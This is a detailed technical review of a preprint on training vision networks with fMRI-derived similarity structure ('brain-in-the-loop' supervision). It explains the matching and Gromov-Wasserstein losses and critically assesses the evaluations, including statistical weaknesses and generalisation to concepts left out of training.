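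In the emotion study, most of the agreement was at the level of categories. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, asked Google's Gemini to estimate the emotions people would report after watching 550 short videos. They built an RDM from the estimates and compared it with one built from people's own reports. To see how much agreement was possible, they split the human ratings into two groups and compared the groups with each other.

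| | RSA correlation | Exact matches | Category matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and people | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Two groups of people | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| Shuffled ratings | about 0 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |

Gemini closes most of the gap between chance and the human level for categories, but very little of it for individual videos. A correlation of 0.56 would not have revealed this difference. The comparison between people is just as important, because it shows that Gemini's 2.4% on the 550 videos should be judged against the 16.4% that two groups of people reach, rather than against 100%.

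### Matching fMRI data

The colour, emotion and THINGS studies all used judgements, which are less noisy than brain recordings. In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) applied the method to fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They divided the participants into two groups of four, averaged each group's RDMs for 515 pictures, and matched the same brain region across the groups. They repeated this with ten different divisions.

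| Region | Exact matches | Category matches |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 21% | 37% |
| Ventral temporal cortex, front part | 11% | 42% |
| Ventral temporal cortex, rear part | 11% | 41% |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | 6.2% | 34% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% |

Primary visual cortex was best for identifying individual pictures. The ventral temporal cortex, a later region involved in recognising objects, had about half as many exact matches but slightly more category matches. This fits the standard account of early and later visual areas. In wrong matches from the later regions, the two pictures often showed the same kind of thing, or related things such as a chair and a dining table.

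Takeda and colleagues also found cases in which a moderate correlation came with no useful matching. RDMs from a part of the thalamus that relays visual signals had a correlation of about 0.4 across groups of mice, but only 2.8% of the pictures matched, against a chance level of 0.85%. However, they don't think GW matching is better than RSA. Matching rates can jump sharply when the data change slightly, and in the human data RSA showed more clearly which brain regions resemble each other.

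The rates in the table also depend on averaging. When Takeda and colleagues tried to match one individual's data to another's, the results were statistically unreliable. Chen and colleagues train on one person at a time, with recordings from a weaker scanner, so GW matching alone probably wouldn't recover which response belongs to which picture. They already have the correct pairs, so it matters more that the distances contain usable information about categories. The group data suggest that distances in later visual areas do. It is less certain that one person's recordings contain enough of this information to reshape a network.

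## The brain-in-the-loop training procedure, step by step

In a preprint released in May 2025, Chen and colleagues apply optimal transport to a batch of brain responses and pictures, and Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance to the neighbours of each matched pair. A few of the preprint's formulas contain small errors that matter for reproducing the method.

### Pictures, responses and labels

Each training run combines 206,848 ImageNet pictures from 150 categories with one person's 6,000 fMRI responses to pictures from the same categories. That is 40 responses and about 1,380 pictures per category.

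At most 1,200 of the pictures ever appeared in the scanner. The other 99.4% have no brain response of their own, so the procedure needs a rule for pairing them with the recordings, and it uses the category label. A response to one swan counts as correctly matched to any picture labelled "swan". (The swan and the owl are really test categories, but they can stand in for any two training categories.)

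The training also uses artificial brain responses, made with a method that Chen and colleagues developed for BrainSem. The method takes the real responses to one category, weights them randomly, drops each one after the first with a probability of one half, and adds up those that remain. A mixture of responses to several swans doesn't correspond to any single photograph, so correct matches can again be defined only by category.

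Chen and colleagues point out that they use no task-specific loss such as classification. It is true that no part of the system has to output a category name, but the labels still determine which pictures and responses belong together. If the fMRI encoder learned to give all 40 swan responses the same arbitrary embedding, and did likewise for every other category, training would gather each category's pictures around a fixed point, much as training a classifier does, and the brain data would serve only as category labels.

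However, the labels don't contain everything the procedure is meant to teach. They separate swans from owls exactly as they separate swans from hammers, and they don't identify swans and owls as birds. If training makes the model represent the two birds as more similar, that information must come from the brain data, the backbone's existing representations, or both.

### The parts that training changes

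Training adjusts three networks:

| Part | Input | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The backbone's embedding of a picture | Two layers, with 256 numbers between them |
| fMRI encoder | One person's voxels from the object, face and place areas | Transformer with 12 layers and eight attention heads |
| Graph network | All the encoded pictures and responses in a batch | Three attention layers with four heads |

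The backbone isn't on the list, so it apparently stays fixed, as CLIP did in BrainSem. The image encoder can emphasise or discard information in the backbone's embedding, but it can't recover anything the backbone failed to represent. Two pictures with the same backbone embedding will therefore also have the same new one. After training, the backbone and image encoder can process a new picture without brain data.

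The brain encoder is much larger than the image encoder. For a backbone that produces 768 numbers per picture, the image encoder has about 0.4 million parameters, assuming its output is as long as its input. A standard 12-layer transformer of the same width has about 85 million. The brain encoder is therefore much more flexible, even though there are far fewer brain responses than pictures.

### Step one: matching responses to pictures

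A batch size of 256 gives up to 65,536 possible matches between responses and pictures. If the batch consists of 256 correct pairs spread evenly over the 150 categories, about 690 of these matches are correct. These are the 256 original pairs and about 435 others that share a category.

The graph network adjusts the encoded responses and pictures before the matching. Its design comes from *SuperGlue* (Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues, 2019), which matches points between two photographs of the same scene. One window corner looks much like another, so a point's surroundings help to identify it. The SuperGlue network updates each point with a weighted average of information from other points, giving the most relevant ones the largest weights. Some layers use points in the same photograph, and others use points in the other photograph.

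Brain-in-the-loop supervision replaces the points with brain responses and pictures. The graph network can then combine a noisy response to an owl with clearer responses to other birds in the batch. This probably makes matching easier, but the better the graph network resolves ambiguous cases, the less the encoders need to change. That is a drawback because the image encoder must work without the graph network after training.

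The group had already tried this design in *Mind Artist* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which redraws pictures from brain activity. They used CLIP to assign each redrawn picture one of 50 category names. The name was correct for 24% of the pictures with graph matching and 12% without it, compared with 2% by chance. This is some evidence that the matching step extracts information about categories, but the test used only 50 pictures and one person's recordings, and the difference is 12 correct pictures against six.

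#### The transport plan

The matching starts from a table S, in which Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between response i and picture j. The cost of a match is 1 − Sᵢⱼ, and the entropy weight ε is 1. The kernel for Sinkhorn's algorithm is therefore

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(1 − Sᵢⱼ)/ε)

This form is consistent with the cost. The printed formula instead has exp(−Sᵢⱼ/ε), with the similarity written as C, which would favour the worst matches. For similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, the consistent kernel gives 0.82 and 0.41, while the printed one gives 0.45 and 0.90. The formula probably came from *Mind Artist*, where C stands for the cost and the same expression is correct.

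Chen and colleagues run 100 Sinkhorn iterations, as Sarlin and colleagues did. With ε = 1 this should be plenty, since the small swan, owl and hammer example was within about 1% of the correct sums after one iteration.

#### The matching loss

The loss for this step is

matching loss = −sum of log Pᵢⱼ − 0.1 × sum of log softmax(S)ᵢⱼ

Both sums run over the correct pairs, in which the response and the picture have the same category label. Pᵢⱼ is the share of response i that the transport plan assigns to picture j. Softmax(S)ᵢⱼ is a simpler share, exp(Sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(Sᵢₖ) over all pictures k in the batch. It is computed without requiring that every picture receive its full weight. The factor 0.1 gives the softmax term a small weight.

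In the earlier example with three responses and three pictures, the plan for ε = 1 assigned shares of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.53 to the correct pairs. The transport part of the loss is then about 2.5 and the softmax part about 0.25, for a total of 2.8. If the embeddings contained no information and every share were a third, the total would be 3.6.

The loss falls when correct pairs get larger shares. Each response's shares have a fixed total, so the other pictures' shares must shrink. For a swan response, an owl picture is as wrong a match as a hammer picture. Like a contrastive loss, this step therefore doesn't reward keeping swan and owl close together, so any such reward must come from step two.

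With ε = 1, the shares also remain small in a large batch. If each of 256 responses had a similarity of 1 to its own picture and −1 to all the others, the plan would still assign only 2.8% of each response to the correct picture, though that would be the largest entry in its row. Sarlin and colleagues avoided this limit by not normalising their embeddings. Their similarity scores can grow during training, so the plan can become sharper as the matches become more certain. Cosine similarities can't exceed 1, so the matching loss here never comes close to zero, and it keeps pushing different categories apart even after the largest entry in every row is the correct one.

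### Choosing neighbours with the Gumbel-Softmax trick

Step one produces a list of pairs, each matching a picture with a response. Step two is to choose neighbours for the picture and the response in each pair, then compare the two sets of neighbours.

Simply taking the nearest items would give a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as an exact transport plan does. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, provide a way round this. For picture i, the method gives every other picture j a score:

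sᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ + gⱼ) / sum of exp(xᵢ · xₖ + gₖ) over all k other than i

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two pictures' embeddings and gⱼ is random noise, computed as −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. With this noise, picking the candidate with the highest score is the same as drawing one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ). The draw favours close neighbours but sometimes picks a more distant one.

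Suppose the swan has a similarity of 0.7 to a duck, 0.6 to an owl and 0.1 to a hammer, and that the noise happens to favour the owl:

| | Similarity | Noise | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duck** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0 |
| **Owl** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1 |
| **Hammer** | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.11 | 0 |

The forward calculation uses the hard choice in the last column, which picks the owl. The backward calculation, which computes the gradients, uses the smooth scores of 0.34, 0.55 and 0.11 instead. This substitution, the "straight-through" version of the trick, gives a gradient that is approximate but not zero.

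Each candidate needs its own noise. The preprint's formula gives all of picture i's candidates the same noise term, which would cancel out, but the accompanying text describes a separate draw for each candidate.

Jang and colleagues also divide the exponents by a temperature. A low temperature makes the scores almost the same as a hard choice but makes the gradients more erratic, so they typically start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Chen and colleagues' formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1.

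This affects how close the "neighbours" are. If the embeddings have unit length, a picture with a similarity of 0.8 is only twice as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.1. In the example above, the hammer would be drawn 22% of the time. Longer embeddings favour similar pictures much more strongly. At length 3, the picture with a similarity of 0.8 would be more than 500 times as likely to be drawn as the other. The preprint doesn't give the length or explain how a method that picks one item at a time produces the 20 neighbours used in step two. Either repeated draws or taking the 20 highest scores would work.

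### Step two: comparing neighbourhoods

The loss for this step has two terms:

structure loss = −sum of s*ᵢⱼ log zᵢⱼ + (100 / W) × sum of ½(D(a, b) − D′(c, d))² × Q(a, c) × Q(b, d)

#### Agreement on neighbours

In the first term, s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the draw picked picture j as a neighbour of picture i, and 0 otherwise. zᵢⱼ is the corresponding smooth score computed from the fMRI embeddings. The sum is a cross-entropy, which is low when the neighbour chosen among the pictures also has a high score among the brain responses. If the draw picks the owl, the term is 0.80 when the owl's score from the fMRI embeddings is 0.45, and 1.61 when it is 0.20.

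Chen and colleagues would ideally count the neighbours the two sides share, but a count has no useful gradient, so they use the cross-entropy instead. Oddly for a method of brain supervision, the hard choice, which usually serves as the correct answer in a cross-entropy, comes from the pictures. The brain scores therefore move towards the network's choice. The network's choice also responds to the brain scores, though only through the approximate gradient.

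#### Agreement on distances

The second term is a GW comparison between 20 neighbours on each side. Its symbols have the following meanings:

- D(a, b) is the cosine distance between responses a and b in the brain neighbourhood.
- D′(c, d) is the cosine distance between pictures c and d in the picture neighbourhood.
- Q is the transport plan between the two neighbourhoods, so Q(a, c) is how much of response a it matches to picture c. Sinkhorn's algorithm computes it, with equal weights for all 20 items.
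- W is the number of correct matches available between the two neighbourhoods, again judged by category label.

GW distance is useful here even though the labels are known, because the two neighbourhoods may contain different things, so their RDMs can't be compared in the ordinary way. For example, a swan picture could have ducks and boats as neighbours, while the matching brain response has ducks and owls.

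Squared differences between cosine distances are very small, so the weight of 100 does not make the GW term dominate the loss. The earlier three-concept example had a GW mismatch of 0.011. Halving it and multiplying by 100/3 gives 0.19. By comparison, the cross-entropy is 5.5 when the brain scores are spread evenly over 255 candidates.

The sum includes only false matches, which pair a picture with a response from another category. As printed, it can fall because training shifts the plan's weight away from the false matches, which is presumably the intention, or because training changes the distances so that the false matches fit better. If the plan swaps the swan and the owl, for example, the sum falls when the network's swan–hammer distance moves towards the brain's owl–hammer distance, which isn't what the network should learn. Chen and colleagues don't report how much each effect contributes.

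#### Local structure and the whole RDM

The GW term compares the 190 pairwise distances among 20 neighbours on each side, while a batch of 256 pictures has 32,640 pairwise distances. The procedure never directly compares the network's full RDM with the brain's.

The way neighbours are chosen determines what this leaves out. A random batch contains on average fewer than two other pictures from the swan's category, so most of the swan's 20 neighbours must come from other categories. If the choice is sharp, they will mainly be similar things, such as other animals. The term then shapes relations among animals and among tools, but hardly affects how far the animals are from the tools. A network could match every neighbourhood quite well and still place whole groups differently from the brain, although overlapping neighbourhoods limit this. If the choice is loose, each neighbourhood is closer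 to a random sample of the batch, and the term also covers broad divisions, such as the one between animals and tools.

Local comparison helps with noisy data because the procedure doesn't have to reproduce every long distance in one person's recordings. But the broad categories used in the tests depend on those long distances. An improvement on these categories would be partly an indirect effect of training, or would come from the matching loss and the choice of neighbours.

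### Why the steps alternate

Responses must be matched well to their pictures before their neighbours are compared. If step one pairs a duck picture with a response to a hammer, the duck's neighbours should be other birds while the response's neighbours should be other tools, so making the two neighbourhoods alike would damage both.

Step two moves the embeddings, which changes the similarities used for the matching. A response that was closest to the wrong picture may now be closest to the right one, so the procedure computes a new transport plan and draws new neighbours. The GW search algorithm alternates for much the same reason, but its distances stay fixed, while here training changes them too.

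Alternating also balances the two losses. The matching loss makes categories distinct without regard to which are related. The structure loss makes the relations agree across the two encoders, but poor embeddings could also minimize it. If both encoders gave every item the same embedding, all distances would be zero and so would the GW mismatch. The matching loss prevents this because it would then be as high as with random guessing.

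### A target that moves

The procedure trains the fMRI encoder along with the image encoder. The distances D(a, b) are distances between fMRI embeddings, so they change during training, whereas in the simplest form of brain supervision the brain's similarity structure stays fixed and the network learns to match it.

This matters because training can remove a mismatch by changing either side. It can change the network's distances to match the brain's, or it can change the fMRI embeddings until their distances match the network's, in which case the network has learned nothing from the brain. Training more likely does some of both, and the larger encoder is on the brain side. A fall in the GW distance between the two sets of embeddings doesn't, on its own, show which set moved.

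Training the fMRI encoder provides the shared space that step one needs, and may also bring out category information that the raw distances obscure, as BrainSem seemed to do. Step two doesn't need a shared space, so it could have compared distances between the pictures with distances between the original voxel patterns, which training can't change. That would have given a noisier target but a clearer test of whether the network became more like the brain.

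The same comparison is still possible after training. WordNet, people's odd-one-out choices, and an RDM computed directly from voxels are all fixed references. Agreement with them is better evidence of a more human-like arrangement than a small distance between two sets of embeddings that were trained to agree.

### The limits that Chen and colleagues state

Chen and colleagues expect the method to be hard to scale because it relies on individual data. The fMRI encoder takes one person's list of voxels as input, and another person's list has a different length and no matching entries. Every new participant therefore needs a new encoder and a new training run, which also produces a different image encoder. Three participants and eight backbones yield 24 reshaped networks, with no obvious way to merge the three versions of each backbone into one.

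They also mention that the study is limited to static images and concepts. They suggest extending it to changing scenes with several kinds of input, including tasks that involve reasoning about time or physical interaction. Suitable recordings exist, since Ying and colleagues adapted video models to fMRI data from a television series. But Ying and colleagues trained their models to predict brain responses. Matching neighbourhoods would first require a way to divide a continuous film into items that can be neighbours.

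## Tests on concepts left out of training

A few hours of brain recordings cover only a small share of the concepts a vision network has to represent, so brain supervision is useful mainly if its effects extend to concepts outside the recordings. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 ImageNet categories, including swan and owl, whose pictures and brain responses they had kept out of training. They had 66,067 pictures of these categories (275 to 2,115 each), but fMRI data for only one picture per category.

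The test concepts were "unseen" only in the brain-supervised training. The backbones had already been trained on very large picture collections, which almost certainly included swans. The comparison is still fair, because the baseline is the same backbone without brain supervision. But the backbone already had features for every test concept, so the tests measure whether a new way of weighting and combining those features carries over to concepts left out of the brain-supervised training.

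### Distance to the brain data

As CLIP-base (the smaller of two CLIP backbones) trained, the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance between its image embeddings and the fMRI embeddings fell steadily. The correlation between GW distance and training progress was −0.93 for the 150 training concepts and −0.91 for the 50 concepts left out of training. The fall for the left-out concepts is evidence that the effect of training generalizes beyond the training concepts.

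It is harder to say what changed, because the fMRI encoder was also being trained. GW distance would also fall if training only moved all the embeddings closer together. Correlating the network's RDM with the one computed directly from voxels would avoid both problems. Chen and colleagues show the reshaped network's RDM for the 50 concepts and describe it as similar to the brain's, but they don't report a correlation.

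### Cluster quality

The silhouette coefficient measures how well a set of embeddings separates into given categories. For each picture, let a be its average distance to the other pictures in its own category, and b its average distance to the pictures in the nearest other category. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and is near 0 where categories overlap. A swan picture with an average distance of 0.30 to other birds and 0.40 to the nearest other category scores 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The coefficient for the whole set is the average score over all pictures.

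With brain supervision, CLIP-base's silhouette score rose from 0.144 to 0.239 for eight broad categories and from 0.044 to 0.127 for three even broader ones. The score for the 50 specific concepts started at 0.231 and also rose. After training, the eight broad categories were about as distinct as the specific concepts had been before it, though at 0.239 the categories still overlap a lot.

However, a silhouette can rise without any concept changing its place. The distance between two pictures depends on how far apart their concepts are and how widely the pictures of each concept are spread. Suppose the distance between concepts contributes 0.20 within a broad category and 0.30 between neighbouring categories, and the spread adds 0.40 to both. The silhouette is then (0.70 − 0.60)/0.70 = 0.14. If training cuts the spread to 0.12 and leaves the concepts in place, the silhouette becomes (0.42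 − 0.32)/0.42 = 0.24. These invented numbers reproduce the reported gain for eight categories. The matching loss tends to reduce the spread, because it pulls pictures with the same label towards the same brain responses.

### Why checkpoints are weak evidence

Chen and colleagues also plotted the silhouette against GW distance for 20 models. The correlation was −0.97 for the 50 specific concepts, −0.95 for the eight broad categories and −0.84 for the three broadest. They found a similar relationship between GW distance and one-shot accuracy during training. They take the silhouette result as strong evidence that alignment with the brain produces better understanding of concepts.

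The 20 models appear to be checkpoints, copies of a network saved at successive points in training. Each checkpoint differs only slightly from the one before, so they are not independent tests of the idea. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. The number of training steps completed would probably correlate with the silhouette about as well as GW distance does. The p-value of 5.8 × 10⁻¹² for the strongest correlation is valid only if the 20 models are independent, so it greatly overstates the evidence.

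A better test would compare separately trained networks at the same point in training, to see whether those with the lowest GW distance also had the best-separated categories. Another would compare the changes between successive checkpoints, which removes the shared trend. If alignment causes the gains, the silhouette should rise most between the checkpoints where GW distance falls most.

### Agreement with WordNet

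The comparison with WordNet mostly avoids the problem of spread. Chen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each concept, which removes most of the variation between individual pictures, and then correlated the distances between the 50 averages with the distances in WordNet.

| | CLIP-base | With brain supervision, three participants |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of concepts together | 0.64 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.70 |
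| One concept's distances at a time, averaged | 0.70 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.74 |

Without brain supervision, the models' distances between concepts already had a substantial correlation of 0.64 with WordNet's, although Chen and colleagues write that these models showed "no such alignment". Brain supervision raised the variation shared by the two sets of distances from about 41% to 48% or 49%, so it improved a hierarchy that was mostly there already rather than creating one.

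The WordNet gain looks smaller than the silhouette gain, which suggests that some of the silhouette gain came from tighter concepts. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, because a change that only makes existing groups more distinct may not show up in a correlation.

### Learning a category from a few pictures

The one-shot tests, which give a classifier a single example of each category, are closer to practical use. Chen and colleagues varied the number of broad categories from two to nine. With two categories (living and non-living things), brain supervision raised CLIP-base's accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points. They report that the brain-supervised model also beat backbones without brain supervision that had 4.9 times as many parameters.

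All the living things in the test are animals, so this large gain concerns the division between animals and artefacts, which is also the clearest division in the brain data. Ordinary networks share it to some extent. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) tested whether brain responses and three ordinary networks represent particular changes between pictures, such as from an artefact to an animal, in corresponding ways. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, the animate–inanimate change scored 0.39, the best of the six main kinds tested, and the next best scored 0.52. Brain supervision therefore probably strengthened a distinction that the backbones already had.

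In another test, the classifier received five pictures of a concept inside a broad category and five of a concept outside it. For example, it might learn that a duck is an animal and an airliner isn't, and then classify the other 48 concepts as animals or not. Chen and colleagues ran this test for 31 broad categories. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for both kinds of test. The one-shot figures are averaged over the different numbers of categories.

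| Backbone | One-shot tests | 31 broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| CLIP-large | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| SimCLR-base | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| SimCLR-large | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2-base | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| DINOv2-large | 3.2 | 9.0 |

The 31 categories are less varied than they might appear because they overlap a good deal. The swan, for example, belongs to four: one with the duck, one with all the birds, one with all the vertebrates and one with all the animals. About a third of the categories contain only two of the 50 concepts. Once one of those two has served as the example, only one of the 48 test concepts belongs to the category, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about the other 47. Chen and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which is appropriate only if the "yes" and "no" cases get equal total weight, but they don't describe any such weighting.

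#### Where the gains were small or absent

DINOv2-small gained almost nothing in the one-shot tests. Only one of its 24 comparisons (eight numbers of categories for each of three participants) was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Its small size doesn't explain this, because SimCLR-small has the same basic design and improved in most of its comparisons, although not reliably with two or four categories.

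Results for the larger DINOv2 models were also not always significant. With the second participant's recordings and eight broad categories, the p-values were 0.17 for DINOv2-base and 0.33 for DINOv2-large. However, a figure caption in the preprint gives P < 0.0001 for one-shot classification with eight categories.

These weak cases could help explain the method. If alignment with the brain produces the gains, the GW distance for DINOv2-small should have barely fallen. If it fell as much as CLIP-base's did, something else must determine whether a backbone benefits. Chen and colleagues report how the GW distance changed only for CLIP-base.

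#### Retrieval and generated text

Some of the other tests are weaker evidence about the network's similarity structure. The method was 7 to 27 percentage points more accurate than earlier decoding methods at identifying which of 50 pictures a person had seen. But this result depends heavily on the fMRI encoder, which has no role when the network processes a new picture by itself. In searches for similar pictures from different categories, the reshaped network matched a beer mug with cups and jugs, but Chen and colleagues give only examples for this test, not a score.

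They also trained a text generator to describe embeddings, once for CLIP-base with brain supervision and once without. They reduced the embeddings to the two directions along which they vary most, picked random points in that plane, and checked whether the generated text matched the category of the nearest real picture. Brain supervision improved accuracy by 15.9% on average. However, they drew the points from the same range for both networks, −5 to 5 in each direction. If one network's embeddings are more spread out, the points will be at different distances from the real pictures in the two networks, which could affect the comparison.

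### What the p-values measure

Many of the reported p-values are extraordinarily small, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸⁹ for the silhouette with eight categories. They come from repeating the test, apparently without repeating the training. For the one-shot tests, Chen and colleagues drew new example pictures 100 times. For the silhouette, they drew a random fifth of the test pictures 50 times. The paired t-test then uses

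t = average gain / (standard deviation of the gain / √n)

where n is the number of repeats. Suppose the average gain is 5 points and its standard deviation is 20. With 100 repeats, t is 2.5, and with 10,000 it is 25. The p-value becomes minute, although nobody has scanned another person or trained another network.

A one-shot result can depend a lot on which swan image is used as the example, and the p-values from the repeats show that the average gain isn't due to a lucky choice. They don't show that the gain would appear if the same training started from different random values, or that it would appear with other people's recordings, since the sample is only three people.

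Results from three people still provide some evidence. If each person's recordings were equally likely to help or to harm, all three would help one time in eight. The WordNet gains were also very similar (0.05, 0.05 and 0.06), which makes a fluke less likely. However, the three training runs used the same pictures, labels and backbone. These could have produced the similar gains instead of the recordings, and the study lacks the control conditions needed to rule this out.

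Kamitani's study is better designed to test whether results generalise across people. It used fMRI data from five people who had seen pictures from the same 150 training and 50 test categories. Kamitani made all the main analysis choices on the first participant's data, then applied them unchanged to the other four. The group is still small, but the choices could not have been adjusted to fit those four participants' data.

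### Do larger backbones help?

Chen and colleagues used brain data partly because the largest DINOv2 they tested was no better at broad categories than the smallest. The two CLIP models didn't differ significantly either. But these encoders are fairly small, with up to 304 million parameters, so the finding may not hold at larger sizes.

Evidence on newer and larger encoders is mixed. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The largest version grouped items by category better than the smallest on all four measures, and one score rose from 0.19 to 0.31. The inputs appear to have been pictures of written words, so part of the improvement may come from reading the words better. Still, the result shows that size can help with categories.

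*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) trained models of human cognition on top of frozen vision encoders from two families, ConvNeXt and EVA02-CLIP, and found that larger encoders didn't consistently improve the models' agreement with human behaviour. The choice of encoder family mattered more than size. The best model's correlation with human behaviour was 0.452, against a ceiling of 0.787. Gokce and colleagues found that alignment with brain responses also levels off as networks grow.

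These results are compatible if larger networks contain more information about categories, but that information has no more influence on the distances between embeddings. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) supports the first half of this explanation. It trained probes, small classifiers that test what information an embedding contains, on models that combine vision with language. The visual embeddings were rich in information about category hierarchies, but the language part of the models did not use it. A probe can learn from many examples which features matter, whereas a one-shot classifier relies on the features that already dominate the embedding. Brain supervision with a fixed backbone can only change which features dominate, so it could plausibly raise one-shot accuracy.

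### How far the tests go beyond training

Tests on "new" data can differ greatly in what was left out of training. The tests below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, though the last two are of a different kind from the others.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Images | Train on some swans and test on others |
| Concepts in familiar broad categories | Train on other birds and test on swans |
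| Whole broad categories | Train without any birds and test on swans |
| People | Train on one person's recordings and compare the network with another person's |
| Datasets | Compare the network with recordings from a different experiment |

Chen and colleagues tested on categories left out of training, but they don't say that they withheld any broad category. Their split between training and test categories comes from Horikawa and Kamitani (2017). *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* aimed to identify objects from brain activity even when their categories were absent from the decoder's training. Chen and colleagues don't list the 150 training categories, but a set of 150 ImageNet categories almost certainly includes animals and vehicles other than those in the test set, and probably other birds and musical instruments.

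The drop in accuracy can be fairly small when the test concepts, and not just the test images, are left out of training. *BrainFLORA* (2025) describes a system that uses fMRI responses to identify which of 100 pictures a person saw. Removing the 100 test concepts from its training lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 20.3%, still far above the 1% expected by chance.

#### When overlap passes for generalisation

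Generalizing to new broad categories can be much harder, and common scores can hide a failure to do so. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined methods that seemed able to redraw any picture from brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The dataset has about 30,000 responses per person, but its pictures form only around 40 clusters, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis. Many test pictures also closely resemble training pictures.

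Shirakawa and colleagues then withheld one cluster at a time from training. When they used features decoded from brain activity to identify the correct cluster, accuracy was often 0%, against a chance level of 2.5%. Yet accuracy often remained above chance on a standard test of whether the decoded features are closer to the correct picture than to another picture chosen at random. They concluded that the methods mostly recognised familiar categories and that an image generator filled in the rest.

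Part of the explanation is mathematical. If a linear model learns to predict features from brain activity, its prediction for any new response is

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the features of the training pictures and m₁ to mₙ are weights that depend on the new response. The output is always a mixture of training examples. A model trained on birds and tools can place a tree only somewhere among mixtures of birds and tools. In simulations, adding more examples of the same clusters didn't solve the problem, but adding more clusters did. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the feature space.

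The Kyoto dataset used for brain-in-the-loop supervision largely avoids this problem. Shirakawa and colleagues found that even the training pictures most similar to each test picture differed substantially from it. Near-duplicates among the pictures shown in the scanner are therefore unlikely to explain Chen and colleagues' gains.

Concepts left out of training can still belong to the same broad categories as those included. If training included a goose, the network may place swans well only because the backbone gives swans and geese similar features. This would still be useful, but the network would be extending what it learned about geese to a similar concept, not applying a general pattern in how people arrange concepts.

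Recognising a coarse division can also raise a model's score on a finer test. Three of the eight broad categories in the one-shot test contain animals and five contain artefacts. A model that could only tell animals from artefacts, and guessed within each group, would get about 24% right if all the concepts counted equally, compared with 12.5% for pure guessing. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the errors that brain supervision corrected were confusions between animals and artefacts, and how many were between finer categories, such as birds and hoofed animals.

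#### Withholding a whole category

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, tested the third rung. They took three systems that reconstruct pictures from fMRI data and removed every picture containing a given broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data. They repeated this for 12 categories and four people. Object recall is the share of objects from the missing category that a detector could still find in the reconstructions:

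| System | Category in training | Category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 |

MindEye2 kept only 22% of its recall, even though its training still included other people's responses to the withheld category. A common score based on CLIP fell much less, from 93.0% to 83.5%. Removing the same number of pictures from other categories had almost no effect. Kim and colleagues found smaller effects when they withheld narrower categories, so results from the second rung do not reliably predict results from the third.

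Brain-in-the-loop supervision may handle concepts left out of training better than these systems do. Kim and colleagues also tested a model that works in the opposite direction and predicts brain responses from pictures. When they withheld a category from training, object recall in pictures reconstructed from the model's predictions was still 87% of its usual level. They attribute this to the pretrained vision network at the model's input, which already represents the missing category sensibly. The benefit almost disappeared when they replaced that network with a randomly initialised one. The image encoder in Chen and colleagues' method also receives its input from a pretrained network.

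A model may predict responses to animals without placing animals correctly among other concepts. Dapello and colleagues also started from pretrained networks, and their gains from macaque recordings didn't extend to object categories missing from the brain data. It isn't known whether gains from brain-in-the-loop supervision extend to missing categories, but testing this wouldn't require new scans. Chen and colleagues could remove all the animals or all the musical instruments from training and see whether test concepts of that kind still improved.

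#### New people and new datasets

A model's predictions can transfer less well to new people than to new pictures. *Rest2Visual* (2025) describes a model that uses a brain scan taken at rest to help predict a person's responses to pictures. It worked well for new pictures, but two of its scores were roughly 60% lower for a person left out of training.

Chen and colleagues' reshaped networks don't need brain data after training, so the equivalent test is whether a network trained on one person's recordings also matches other people's. Lu and Wang found that their networks did. Chen and colleagues had three participants, so they could have compared each network with the voxel RDMs of the other two participants, but they don't report this comparison.

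The best evidence on new datasets comes from Gokce and colleagues, whose small gains from predicting brain responses mostly carried over to other recordings. Chen and colleagues' closest test is the odd-one-out task, which uses photographs from THINGS and thousands of people's choices, but no new brain data.

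## Agreement with human similarity judgements

The odd-one-out judgements in THINGS measure what people find similar, which WordNet and silhouette scores do not. The brain-in-the-loop training did not use these judgements. Chen and colleagues report that CLIP-base chose the same picture as people 49.94% of the time with brain supervision, compared with 43.74% without it. Guessing would give 33.3%.

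The noise ceiling, the best possible score, is 66.67%, which is 33.3 points above guessing. Brain supervision raised the network's score by 6.2 points, which is 19% of that range and 27% of the gap between the starting score and the ceiling. The final score is still only about halfway from guessing to the ceiling.

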